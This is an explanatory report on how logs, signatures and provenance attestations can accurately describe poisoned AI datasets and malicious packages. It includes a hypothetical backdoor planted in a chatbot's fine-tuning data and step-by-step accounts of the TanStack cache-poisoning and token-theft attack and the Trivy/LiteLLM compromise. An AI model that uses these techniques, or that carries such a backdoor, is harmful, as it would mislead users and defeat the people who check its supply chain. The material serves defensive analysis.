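# Oversight tools that accurately record flawed AI data, models and software

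## What a record proves and what it takes on trust

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems mostly judge them from records. They read logs of who changed what and reports from security scanners, check signatures on downloaded files, compare test scores and consult inventories of components. Oversight tools produce these records by logging, documenting, signing, scanning, filtering or scoring an AI system or its parts.

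An oversight tool can work as designed and still leave its readers with a false belief. If someone plants false examples in a dataset before anyone logs it, the log will accurately describe a bad dataset. It will have no forged entries and will pass every check. The weak point is a trust assumption, which is a condition that must hold for readers to interpret the log correctly but that the log does not test.

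### The parts of an AI system and where they come from

A bank's chatbot makes a convenient example. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an imaginary one that answers customers' mortgage questions. The bank takes a language model from an outside provider, trains it further on its own customer-service transcripts and mortgage policies (this is fine-tuning), and releases it to some of its web and mobile users. Add the likely stages before the bank's own and the chain looks roughly like this:

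web pages → curated dataset → base model → fine-tuned model → deployed chatbot

Software libraries, many written by people the bank has never met, carry out the step at every arrow. Each dataset, library, test set or set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) is called an artifact. Earlier stages are called upstream and later ones downstream. Google (2023) compared this process to ordinary software development, with training as a kind of build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, and training data as a dependency, something the build takes in from elsewhere. Google (2025) later counted at least three separate stages in developing a typical application and noted that tampering is possible along the way.

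*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its domestic and foreign partners, warns that inaccurate material harms the models trained on it and any later models built on those. Data poisoning means deliberately putting false or harmful examples in training data to change how a model behaves. It can simply make the model worse, or it can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that shows only when a particular trigger appears. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a coalition that writes standards for labelling the origin of digital files, gives the example of a face-recognition system that lets an attacker log in as someone else.

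### What each kind of record can establish

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a bit string of fixed length and notes that changing a single bit of the input yields a completely different result. If two hashes match, the file is, for all practical purposes, the same one that someone hashed earlier. How useful a match is depends on when they hashed it. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and a domain can expire and pass to a new owner who changes the content. The NSA tells curators to attach a hash to every item they list, so that anyone who downloads the items later can discard those that have changed. This doesn't help with data crawled directly from the open web, because no curator had an original version to hash.

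A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a signer, who uses a private key to produce a mark that anyone can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a proper signature provides assurance of where the data came from, that nobody has changed it, and that the signer cannot later deny having signed. A model usually comes as several files, so *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file and signs the whole list once. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

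*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says a valid signature guarantees that nobody tampered with the model between the time the producer signed it and the time the consumer checked it. If an insider alters the weights after training but before signing, the signature will still be valid, which is one reason CoSAI wants producers to sign as early as they can.

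Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. Under SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, it describes who built the artifact, by what process and from what inputs. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, and signed provenance is one kind. The reliability of provenance varies widely. At SLSA's Build Level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform signs it, and at Level 3, the platform also keeps the signing key out of reach of customers' build steps.

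People can sign statements about nearly anything. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process and these inputs produced it) and property claims (it got this score on that benchmark). All of them end with "as attested by identity A", so their reliability depends mostly on A. A valid signature on a test score shows that A reported the score, but not that A ran the test properly. CoSAI first tells consumers to decide whether they trust the signer, then says that those with a valid signature "can believe the information contained in the attestation". If the claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that signer less from then on, which is reasonable but comes after consumers may have relied on the claim.

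A bill of materials is a structured list of a system's components, which for AI include models and datasets as well as software. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible. On its own, the list shows only what somebody wrote down. C2PA points out that files in version 2.3 of SPDX, a popular format for such lists, are unsigned, so an attacker can rewrite the checksums inside them.

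### Four findings that readers run together

It is easy to see that a signature or a log has passed its check and come away believing more than the check covered. There are at least four separate findings here:

| Finding | The question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact record | Has anyone changed the entry since its author wrote it? | Linked hashes, signatures, a ledger that accepts only additions |
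| Right artifact | Is this the file that the entry describes? | A fresh hash of the file, compared with the one on record |
| Stated source | Did it come from the party or process named? | A signature or attestation from an identity the reader recognises |
| Soundness | Is it correct, and safe to use? | Verification: testing the artifact, or the process that made it, for the property that matters |

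Hashes and signatures can verify everything in this table except soundness. The organisations that run signing systems are mostly candid about this limit. *Security model and considerations*, published by PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, uses a sample package to explain it. The attestation shows that the file came unmodified from a particular code repository, but users must decide for themselves whether to trust that repository. PyPI adds that, strictly speaking, a valid signature proves that someone had access to the publishing identity at build time. An intruder with the same access would get a valid signature too. npm's *Generating provenance statements* includes a similar caveat for JavaScript packages, and malicious packages with valid proof of origin did appear in May 2026.

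Harmful code can also enter software without an intruder. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* describes a developer who sells a popular extension to a new owner, who then changes the code to mine bitcoin at the users' expense. The new owner can follow every proper process while doing this. SLSA treats trust in the producer as separate from integrity and leaves it out of scope.

With ordinary software, a suspicious user can follow the provenance back to the source code and read it. SLSA relies on this: one of its principles is to trust code over individuals, because code is static and people can analyse it. Model weights can't be checked by reading them. *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), devoted an episode to this difference, explaining that nobody can find malware in a model just by looking at its weights and that malicious code can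 be detected only when it runs. Tracing a model back to its training data doesn't solve the problem. SLSA stops tracing at the "source", which it defines as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, but nobody has reviewed a whole crawl of the web, and NSA warns against assuming that such collections are clean.

In a white paper on its Content Credentials, which are signed provenance labels for files, C2PA (2025) explains that a credential carries no judgement on whether the provenance data is true. It shows that the data is well formed, free from tampering and from a signer on a known trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification states much the same limit as a guiding principle. But C2PA blurs this limit in its guidance for machine learning, which promises "secure predictions" from a model trained on protected data and software, where "protected" means hashed and signed.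 If the data was bad before it was hashed, the predictions can be bad too, and the credential will still be valid.

### A poisoned dataset in an intact log

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail for language models that logs technical events and human decisions from the choice of data to deployment. They wrote a small open-source Python library to show that it is practical. The design is careful, and it makes the trust assumption easy to locate.

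Each event in their scheme has an identifier, a timestamp, the system and actor responsible, an event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, two hashes and, optionally, a signature. The two hashes link the events into a chain. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the rule is:

hash₁ = SHA-256(event₁ + "GENESIS")

hashₙ = SHA-256(eventₙ + hashₙ₋₁)

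The first event has nothing before it, so the chain starts from a fixed value, the word "GENESIS". Each hash feeds into the next, so editing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain from that point on. An auditor runs `verify_log`, which replays the chain from the start and returns true or false, the number of events checked, and the position of the first mismatch, if any.

Now suppose a contractor who prepares the bank's transcripts slips in a few hundred invented calls. In these calls, the bank's agent steers anyone who mentions a certain broker towards an unsuitable loan. The bank's team registers the file and starts logging only after the contractor hands it over.

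| Event | What the log holds | What nobody tested |
|---|---|---|
| DatasetRegistered | Name, version, origin, row count, preprocessing summary, content hash | Whether the calls took place |
| Approval | Who authorised the dataset, and why | Whether the description behind the decision was right |
| FineTuneStart to FineTuneEnd | Learning rate, batch size, random seed, loss after each pass | What the model learned from the invented calls |
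| Evaluation | A good score on ordinary mortgage questions | Questions that mention the broker |
| Approval | Who authorised the release, and for which users | Whether the score covered the risk |
| DeploymentCompleted | Model version, time, settings | Nothing new |

Every entry in the middle column is true. The file had that many rows, the manager approved it, and the model got that score. `verify_log` correctly returns true. But the contractor poisoned the file before registration, where the chain starts, so the hashes protect the description of a poisoned file as well as they would protect the description of a good one.

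The content hash in the DatasetRegistered event is optional. If the team leaves it out, the log identifies the dataset only by name and version number, and someone could later swap the file without breaking the hash chain. With the hash chain alone, someone could also delete the last few entries and the rest would still replay cleanly. Someone with control of the whole log could even recompute every hash from "GENESIS" onwards. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures for each writer and anchoring the log to an outside timestamping service. Either would make that kind of rewriting much harder, but neither would help with the contractor.

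The paper acknowledges several limits. An audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. A busy system can generate millions of records, and most real deployments combine several components whose logs someone has to match up. The paper also raises questions about who controls access to the logs, how long to keep them and whether employers might use them to monitor staff. It does not list the possibility that the logged information is false. This may be because it addresses a different problem, which is that some organisations cannot reconstruct what they did at all.

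The log helps investigators trace that problem. In the paper's scenario, a customer follows the chatbot's guidance, later hears from the bank's underwriters that the mortgage it recommended was unsuitable, and complains to a loan officer, who passes the complaint on. Instead of piecing together versions, settings and approvals from email threads and memory, the bank's investigators can look up which model was live on the day of the advice, which dataset version went into it, who approved it and on what grounds. Once somebody finds the invented calls, they can search for the dataset's identifier to find every logged model that the bank trained on it and every place where one is running. The hash chain also stops the approving manager from quietly editing the entry with their name on it.

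But somebody has to find the calls first, and the log is little help with that. One reason, according to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), is that existing systems tend either to give detailed provenance that outsiders cannot verify or to protect logs that leave out the history of individual samples. The bank's investigators would know which file to look at but would still have to search it row by row.

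### A guarantee with a condition attached

If the transcripts were sound when they entered the record, and nobody has altered the record since, then the model in production comes from sound transcripts. The bank's log can establish the second condition, but the first is a trust assumption that needs its own test. NSA says that before taking in a dataset, the consumer or curator should verify "as much as possible" that it contains nothing malicious or inaccurate, and sign it as part of that process. The signature would be equally valid if they checked the data only after signing it, or never checked it.

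In a supply chain, the bank assumes that the model provider checked its data, the provider assumes that the dataset's curator did, and the curator may have checked only that the files were intact. Each can still hold an accurate record from the one before. SLSA's rules explicitly allow for this. A package's SLSA level is independent of its dependencies' levels, so a package at Build Level 3 may contain components with no provenance at all. The levels are independent because otherwise work would have to start at the beginning of the chain, and nobody downstream could make progress until it was done. Somebody can still choose to apply SLSA to each dependency in turn.

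Trust assumptions can also fail when no supplier misbehaves. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) examines when a team may rely on an old test result instead of rerunning the test. Its evidence records tie each measurement to hashes of the inputs, to the policy in force and to the deployment context, so that a result doesn't silently carry over to a changed system. The paper draws a warning from ordinary software, where tools that skip unnecessary rebuilding or retesting need a complete list of dependencies. Those lists are often wrong, and earlier researchers found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. Rattle, a build tool, traces the real dependencies instead of relying on the declared ones.

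Designers sometimes acknowledge that a condition is untested. *Attestream* (2026) presents a ledger for streams of training data. To keep receiving data, the recipient must register the hash of a model trained on each delivery. The authors list the "semantic truth of reports" among their limitations. The ledger confirms that the recipient registered a hash, but the hash could be of anything. A recipient who trains no model can register junk each round for a blockchain processing fee of about 177,000 units of gas. The authors think cryptographic proofs of training could close this gap.

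### Honest error, poisoning and a compromised tool

An assumption can be false because someone made a mistake or because someone poisoned the data. As an example of a mistake, NSA describes an upstream data feed that changes from miles to kilometres after the model has learned from miles. In both cases the log contains accurate entries about a bad artifact, and the remedy starts with testing the contents. The cause matters more for the next steps, since a person who poisoned one dataset may have poisoned others. NSA suggests that gradual changes in a system's performance point to natural drift and abrupt ones to an attack. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it would miss the bank contractor's backdoor, which changes nothing visible until a customer mentions the broker.

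A compromised tool puts the record itself in doubt. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA cites, intruders took over the company's build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed it. A compromised platform might record false provenance, or it might accurately record itself as the official builder of a malicious package.

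SLSA accepts that people have to trust some platforms, and recommends trusting few of them and hardening those. It also discusses checking them by having two or more independent platforms build the same package from the same inputs, so that anyone can compare the results bit for bit. This works only if the platforms are independent. If they all run the same pipeline software, an attacker who finds one vulnerability in it can compromise them all. Rebuilding also doesn't protect against bad source code or dependencies, since every platform would build the same flawed package from them.

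## Malicious software packages with valid proof of origin

On 11 May 2026, an attacker got malicious code into a project's official releases without taking over a build platform, which the SolarWinds intruders had to do. The releases came with valid proof of origin.

The project was TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Developers download them from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. TanStack releases them through a build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into published packages. The attacker used that pipeline to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes.

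### From 42 packages to more than 170

TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote a postmortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces in full. It reports 42 affected packages, with two bad versions of each, published between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), gives the same figures. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, lists the packages by name, and 42 of them are TanStack's, again with two versions each. The versions reached npm in two bursts, the first at 19:20:39 and the second at 19:26:14.

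The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It collected access keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm from the machine, then found other packages that the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. Researchers named the worm Mini Shai-Hulud and attribute it to TeamPCP, which they also link to the compromise of the security scanner Trivy two months earlier.

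Counts of the worm's wider spread are less precise. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports a total of about 170 packages on npm and PyPI, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* cites a count of more than 170 on npm and two on PyPI. These totals appear to include TanStack's 42 packages, although some reports describe the 170 as packages that the worm reached after TanStack.

The worm reached AI developers through both registries. One of the two PyPI packages was `guardrails-ai`, which NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* describes as a Python framework for building AI applications. The attacker published a malicious version at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May. The other was `mistralai`, the kit developers use to call the French company Mistral AI's models. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to an affected developer's device and found no impact on its wider infrastructure. The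 malicious npm versions of its kit failed because they referred to a file that didn't exist, but the PyPI version worked and stayed up for about three hours.

Companies that used TanStack's packages also had to clean up. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware hit two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Anyone with a working copy of such a certificate could sign a fake app as OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update by 12 June. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates or accessed user data. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage stayed within the company's GitHub environment.

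### How a stranger's code reached the release job

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by editing a copy of its code and sending a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edit. TanStack had an automated job that measured how much a proposed change would increase the size of its packages. To do this, the job had to build the proposed code, which meant running any code a stranger had put in it.

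The job's author had seen the danger, so they gave the job read-only permissions and left a comment calling it untrusted. GitHub Actions, the service that runs these jobs, caches downloaded components so that later jobs don't have to download them again. But read-only permissions don't stop a job from writing to that cache, and the measuring job shared it with the job that releases TanStack's packages.

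The attacker opened a pull request at about 10:49 UTC on 11 May. TanStack's ordinary test job could not run until a maintainer approved this first-time contributor, and nobody did. The measuring job ran at once because it used a different trigger, which skips that approval. By 11:29 it had saved a cache containing the attacker's files. Two minutes later, the attacker removed every change from the pull request, which made it look harmless, and closed it.

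The poisoned cache then sat unused for almost eight hours. Shortly after 19:15, maintainers merged two unrelated fixes, and each merge started the release job. The job looked for a cache under a label computed from a hash of the project's dependency list. The hash was correct, but it covered only the list, not the files stored under that label, so the job restored the attacker's files and ran them.

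npm could have refused the upload at this point, but the release job had the right to publish. Under an arrangement called trusted publishing, npm accepts packages from a job that presents a short-lived identity token from GitHub, which shows the repository and workflow the job belongs to. (A workflow is the file of instructions for a job.) This spares maintainers from keeping a long-lived password that a thief could steal. The attacker's code took the token from the job's memory and uploaded the packages directly. TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the tests before it had failed.

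Every check passed. The measuring job could not write to the source code, the release job found a cache with the right label, and npm received a genuine token from the right workflow. None of these checks covered who had filled the cache or which part of the job was publishing. According to the postmortem, the attack needed all three weaknesses to succeed. None of the three was new. A researcher had documented the cache technique in 2024, and the method for extracting the token came word for word from an attack in March 2025.

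When Linsley published this account, he listed as an open question whether the measuring job had called the caching component in the way he described. Someone still had to confirm this from the job's logs. The advisory gives the same explanation of the attack, but it draws on TanStack's investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### What the attestations recorded

npm's proof of origin depends on Sigstore, a public signing service that saves developers from having to guard a private key for years. A job presents its identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and gets a short-lived certificate tied to that identity. It signs a statement about the package, and a public log called Rekor stores a record of the signature. According to npm, the log helps people detect tampering if someone compromises the registry. Here the registry was working normally and the identity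 was genuine, so Sigstore had no forgery to expose.

The statement itself is a short form. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that it links a package to its source repository and to the build instructions used to publish it. It starts with the package's name, version and hash. In the TanStack attack, a matching hash meant only that a user had received the malicious file intact. Kurmi printed the remaining fields from one of the malicious packages:

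| Field | Recorded value | Why it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Statement type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | The statement followed that format |
| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | The attacker's code ran inside one |
| Repository | `TanStack/router` | The release job belonged to that repository |
| Branch | `main` | A maintainer's merge into the main branch had started the job |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | This was TanStack's real release workflow, and nobody had modified it |
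| Builder | GitHub-hosted runner | The job ran on a machine that GitHub supplied |
| Run | 25691781302, first attempt | That run was in progress when the package reached npm |

A suspicious user who followed these fields back to the source would have found nothing wrong. The maintainers had never merged the attacker's pull request, so the main branch was clean. The malicious file existed only in the published package. Tracing a package to its source and reading the code is normally a good check, but here it would have given false reassurance.

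The form also has no field for the step that published the package. A reader would naturally conclude that `release.yml`, run on the main branch, had produced this package, which is only loosely true. The workflow as written would have produced a different package, and in this run it would have published nothing.

There is also some doubt about whether the build platform or the malware wrote the attestations. In its reply to coverage of the attack, the SLSA project calls them a record of what the build platform observed. Kurmi found that the malware could write such statements itself and use the stolen token to obtain a signing certificate. The attacker couldn't impersonate a repository without its token, but may have filled in some of the other fields accurately only because accurate values were the most convincing.

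### The dispute over Level 3

Kurmi, in an article for StepSecurity, described the packages as carrying "valid SLSA Build Level 3" attestations and called the worm the first documented on npm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. Hartman repeated the Level 3 description a week later, crediting the security firms Wiz, StepSecurity and Snyk. Level 3 is SLSA's highest build level, so this sounded like a failure of its strongest build protection.

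The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the security level was too low. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and a platform that met the Level 3 rules would have blocked this attack route.

According to *Build*, SLSA's official description of the levels, Level 2 addresses tampering after a build and Level 3 addresses tampering during one. Evading Level 2 takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform". At Level 3, the platform must keep the signing key away from build steps and prevent runs from influencing one another, even within the same project. An attacker should then have to exploit a flaw in the platform, which most adversaries cannot do.

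TanStack's pipeline met neither requirement. The measuring job influenced the release job through the cache, and code in the release job could access the identity used to sign provenance. SLSA's detailed rules explicitly require that cache poisoning be impossible.

SLSA has an interest in protecting the reputation of Level 3, but it drew this distinction before the attack. SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) described npm provenance as Level 2 three years earlier and announced a separate tool for developers who wanted Level 3. GitHub makes the same distinction for its related product, Artifact Attestations, which reaches Level 2 by default and Level 3 only with additional setup. The blog Engineer in Tokyo also discusses why that product reaches Level 2 and what it would need to go further.

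The form that Kurmi printed doesn't include a level. A level describes the platform, so a reader has to look up what the named builder guarantees. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms* says that consumers can't trust a platform for Level 3 without some proof that its provenance is unforgeable and its builds are isolated. Neither a valid signature nor a form in SLSA's format provides that proof. Kurmi is more accurate elsewhere in his article, where he writes that the malware makes packages "appear to have" Level 3 provenance.

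SLSA is right about the label. The guarantee that failed was weaker than Level 3 provenance and had a documented gap, so the failure does not show that moving to Level 3 would be pointless. The reports were still right about the practical danger, because a developer who had checked that a TanStack package had valid provenance would have installed the malware anyway.

### How far Level 3 isolation would have helped

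The attack depended on the measuring job leaving files for the release job to pick up. Isolated caches would have prevented this, so SLSA's claim that isolation would have blocked the attack is sound, though it covers only one route into the build.

To provide that isolation at Level 3, GitHub has developers call a shared, reusable workflow to generate provenance instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. A team worried about this attack would also need to check how the workflow uses caches, since signing provenance somewhere safer doesn't help much if the build still starts from poisoned files.

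Level 3 also doesn't control what enters a build through legitimate channels. If the same malicious code had arrived in a library that TanStack depended on, or in a pull request that a reviewer approved by mistake, an isolated platform would have built the package as instructed and signed an accurate statement about it. SLSA's own documentation acknowledges that provenance cannot establish whether the code that ran was what the producer intended. It adds that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the resulting attestation can repair the damage.

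That concession applies beyond the dispute over levels. Isolation can justify more confidence that a package came from the stated source and build process, but the producer still has to check that both are sound, and consumers have to decide whether to rely on that check.

The weaker guarantee is still useful, as the same worm's attack on PyPI showed. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that the malicious version 2.4.6 of `mistralai` had no matching tag, commit or release run in Mistral's repository. The upload had bypassed the company's normal release pipeline. A user who required a matching release run would have rejected it, but the same rule would have allowed all 84 TanStack packages because they came from TanStack's normal pipeline.

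### The failed runs and the people who noticed

GitHub had marked both publishing runs as failed. The first ended at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its packages reached npm, and the second ended six seconds after its packages arrived. A release job that fails its tests shouldn't publish anything, so new packages from a failed run were a clear sign of trouble. The attestation contained the run's number, so anyone who looked it up could have seen the failure. SLSA notes that the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

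TanStack had no internal alert for this, which its postmortem lists first among the things that could have gone better. The postmortem also describes the test failures as lucky. The malware happened to break the tests, and a more careful attacker might have published unnoticed for hours longer.

Outsiders raised the alarm. Kurmi credits StepSecurity's automated package scanner with the detection, and his comparison of a clean version with a compromised one shows how much there was to notice:

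| Property | Clean version | Compromised version |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 101 | 124 |
| Download size | 190 KB | 905 KB |
| Large unlisted file in the top folder | Absent | Present |
| Publisher | TanStack's trusted publisher | TanStack's trusted publisher |

Someone who checked only the publisher would have seen no difference between the two. The evidence was in the package's contents, including a file larger than two megabytes that didn't belong to any folder the package declared.

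The postmortem isn't consistent about who found the problem, or when. Its summary credits Kurmi with finding it within 20 minutes. In its timeline, a researcher with the username carlini opened a public report at about 19:50, roughly 30 minutes after the first packages appeared and 24 minutes after the second set. That report initially listed 14 of the 42 packages. Several people may well have found the malware independently, and the security company Socket also phoned Linsley soon afterwards. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) repeats the 20-minute figure, but the timeline puts it closer to 30.

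### Which remedies would have caught it

An alert on packages published from failed runs would have been easy to set up and effective here. SLSA estimates that it could have shortened the exposure "by hours", which seems optimistic, since an alert at 19:20:47 would have come about half an hour before the public report. Most of the later delay arose because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to remove them. An early alert would have started that process sooner but not shortened it. It would also miss packages published by malware that let the tests pass.

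Independent rebuilding can protect users even if the attacker makes no mistakes. A rebuilder working on its own machines would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache, so the packages in its repository would not have contained the malware. If the same source always produces an identical package, comparing the rebuilt packages with those on npm would also have exposed the tampering. Users benefit only if they download from the rebuilder or wait for the comparison, and someone has to pay for the second set of builds.

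SLSA also recommends source attestations, which its current version 1.2 covers in a separate Source Track. For each change to the source code, these record whether the branch had protections, whether the change met the review rules and who was involved. They are a good defence against someone slipping malicious code past reviewers, but they would probably not have caught the TanStack attack, because the attacker's code never entered the main branch.

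Few organisations can check every kind of attestation for every component they use. SLSA addresses this with the verification summary attestation (VSA). A trusted verifier examines several attestations, decides whether the package meets a policy and signs a single summary, so that consumers have only one thing to check. This makes careful checking practical, but it adds another signed statement whose value depends on what the verifier checked. A verifier that looked only at provenance would have approved all 84 packages, whereas one that also compared each package with its previous version might well have flagged a download that had grown almost fivefold.

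A cruder defence is to wait before installing new package versions. StepSecurity sells a private registry that holds them back for a set period, ten days in Kurmi's example. OpenAI was introducing a minimum package age when the worm struck, but the two affected employees' devices didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI says the updated configuration would have prevented the download. The age limit could have done that, but the provenance-validation software OpenAI was also adding would have found the TanStack provenance valid. Waiting depends on other people inspecting the packages in the meantime.

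Hartman advises developers to stop treating provenance as sufficient, pin the exact versions they use and compare hashes with a known-good baseline. This protects a developer who recorded the hash of a clean version in April, but one who recorded their first hash at 19:30 on 11 May would have used the malware's hash as the baseline, so every later comparison would have matched.

TanStack cleared its caches, removed the risky trigger and pinned the third-party components in its workflows to fixed versions. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that it was also considering restrictions on pull requests, which would make attacks like this harder but might discourage the volunteers that open-source projects depend on. For publishing, the postmortem proposes either having a person review each release or detecting packages that come from an unexpected step in the workflow.

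## A security scanner that reported normally while stealing credentials

TeamPCP, the group that researchers connect with the TanStack worm, had already reached AI developers in March 2026 through a security tool the developers used. The tool, Trivy, is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it automatically in their build pipelines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*. On 19 March, the attackers released altered versions of Trivy that also stole passwords and keys. LiteLLM, a Python library that lets developers call more than 100 AI models in the same format, ran one of these versions. On 24 March, the attackers used a stolen credential to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

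### What a scanner can see in a build pipeline

A pipeline runs steps such as testing, scanning and publishing code on a machine called a runner. Teams that use GitHub often borrow ready-made steps, known as actions, from other developers. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* explains that the runner executes whatever code an action contains and gives it full access to the runner's secrets and network. Those secrets can include cloud keys and publishing passwords.

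Trend Micro calls scanners "uniquely dangerous" targets because they need to read so much. That is partly true, since a scanner can't check a configuration file it can't open, but Trivy didn't need LiteLLM's publishing credentials to look for vulnerabilities. According to Dholakia and Jaff (2026) in *Security Townhall Updates*, every step in LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for PyPI and two other distribution channels. Any step could therefore read them, including the Trivy scan.

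### Two ways in for the altered scanner

The attackers first got into Trivy's pipeline in late February, using a misconfigured job to steal a privileged token. Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) notes that another scanner had found the flaw months earlier and nobody had fixed it. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the team missed some. The attackers still had working access on 19 March.

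At about 17:43 UTC that day, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version labels on `trivy-action`, the GitHub action that runs Trivy. Microsoft (2026) reports that they also moved all seven labels on a companion action. These labels, called tags, point to commits, which are saved states of the code. Anyone with write access can point a tag at a different commit without changing the release page's name, date or description. A pipeline that had used version 0.24.0 for months now received the attackers' code under that label.

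The attackers copied the author, dates and message from each original commit. But the copies lacked the originals' GitHub signatures, and commits dated 2021 had a parent commit from March 2026. A pipeline that fetches code by tag doesn't check for either discrepancy. GitHub even displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers locked the releases after altering them. In that case, the badge would have correctly shown that the releases were locked, even though they contained malicious code.

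LiteLLM was exposed in a simpler way. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, found that its pipeline installed the newest Trivy from Aqua's package repository without specifying a version or checking a hash. The attackers had published a malicious version, 0.69.4, so a pipeline that ran while it was the newest version would install it automatically.

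### A normal scan and a stolen token

CrowdStrike compared the altered action with the original and found that its start-up script had grown from 2,855 bytes to 17,592. About 105 lines of new code ran first, collecting credentials and sending them to a web address that resembled Aqua's. The rest of the script was a working copy of the original, so the real scan still ran and gave normal output. Someone reading the pipeline's log would have seen a successful step. Aqua says that version 0.69.4 of the program, which LiteLLM installed, behaved similarly, running the real scanner and the malicious code in parallel.

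A clean report from the altered Trivy could therefore have been accurate, because it covered only the software that the team had asked Trivy to scan, not Trivy itself. But the attackers controlled the program and could also have falsified its results, so a team that ran it would be wise to repeat its scans with an unaltered copy.

The bank's audit log worked correctly but recorded bad data, so testing the transcripts would have removed the problem. With Trivy, the harm came from running the scanner, so testing the code it scanned would have made no difference, and a pipeline with no scanner would have been safer during those hours. Trivy was itself an upstream artifact that its users downloaded and ran without checking.

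The theft from LiteLLM probably happened on 19 March. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) dates it to 24 March, but according to Aqua, Trivy version 0.69.4 was available only from about 18:22 to 21:42 UTC on 19 March. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that users could pull compromised Trivy images from Docker Hub until 23 March, but LiteLLM didn't install Trivy from there. If the earlier date is right, the attackers had a working publishing token for five days before they used it.

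They uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main branch. The official advisory, reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), also traces the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy. According to Snyk, the malicious file in 1.82.8 passed hash checks, as TanStack's packages later did.

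Both versions stole credentials from the machines that ran them, and those credentials could give the attackers publishing rights to more projects. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as a cycle that continues as long as the malware finds useful credentials.

CrowdStrike had found the Trivy compromise by monitoring its customers' runners, where it saw a spike in suspicious scripts. Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware by accident. He was testing a coding tool that installed LiteLLM in the background, and his computer ran out of memory because a bug made the malware launch itself over and over. He opened a public report at 11:48 UTC. According to Snyk, the attackers then posted 88 comments on it from 73 accounts in under two minutes and closed it from a LiteLLM maintainer's account.

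### Forty minutes or three hours

Published figures for how long the bad versions were available differ more than fourfold. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch counted downloads over a 46-minute window, and Willison (2026) gives FutureSearch's exact download total.

| Source | Time available | Downloads in that time |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No count |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
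| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | No count |

PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The short estimates can't cover the whole period, since a 40-minute window would have ended before that first report. PyPI's figure of about two and a half hours is the best available because PyPI carried out the quarantine. Snyk's estimate, from 10:39 to about 13:38, is nearly half an hour longer.

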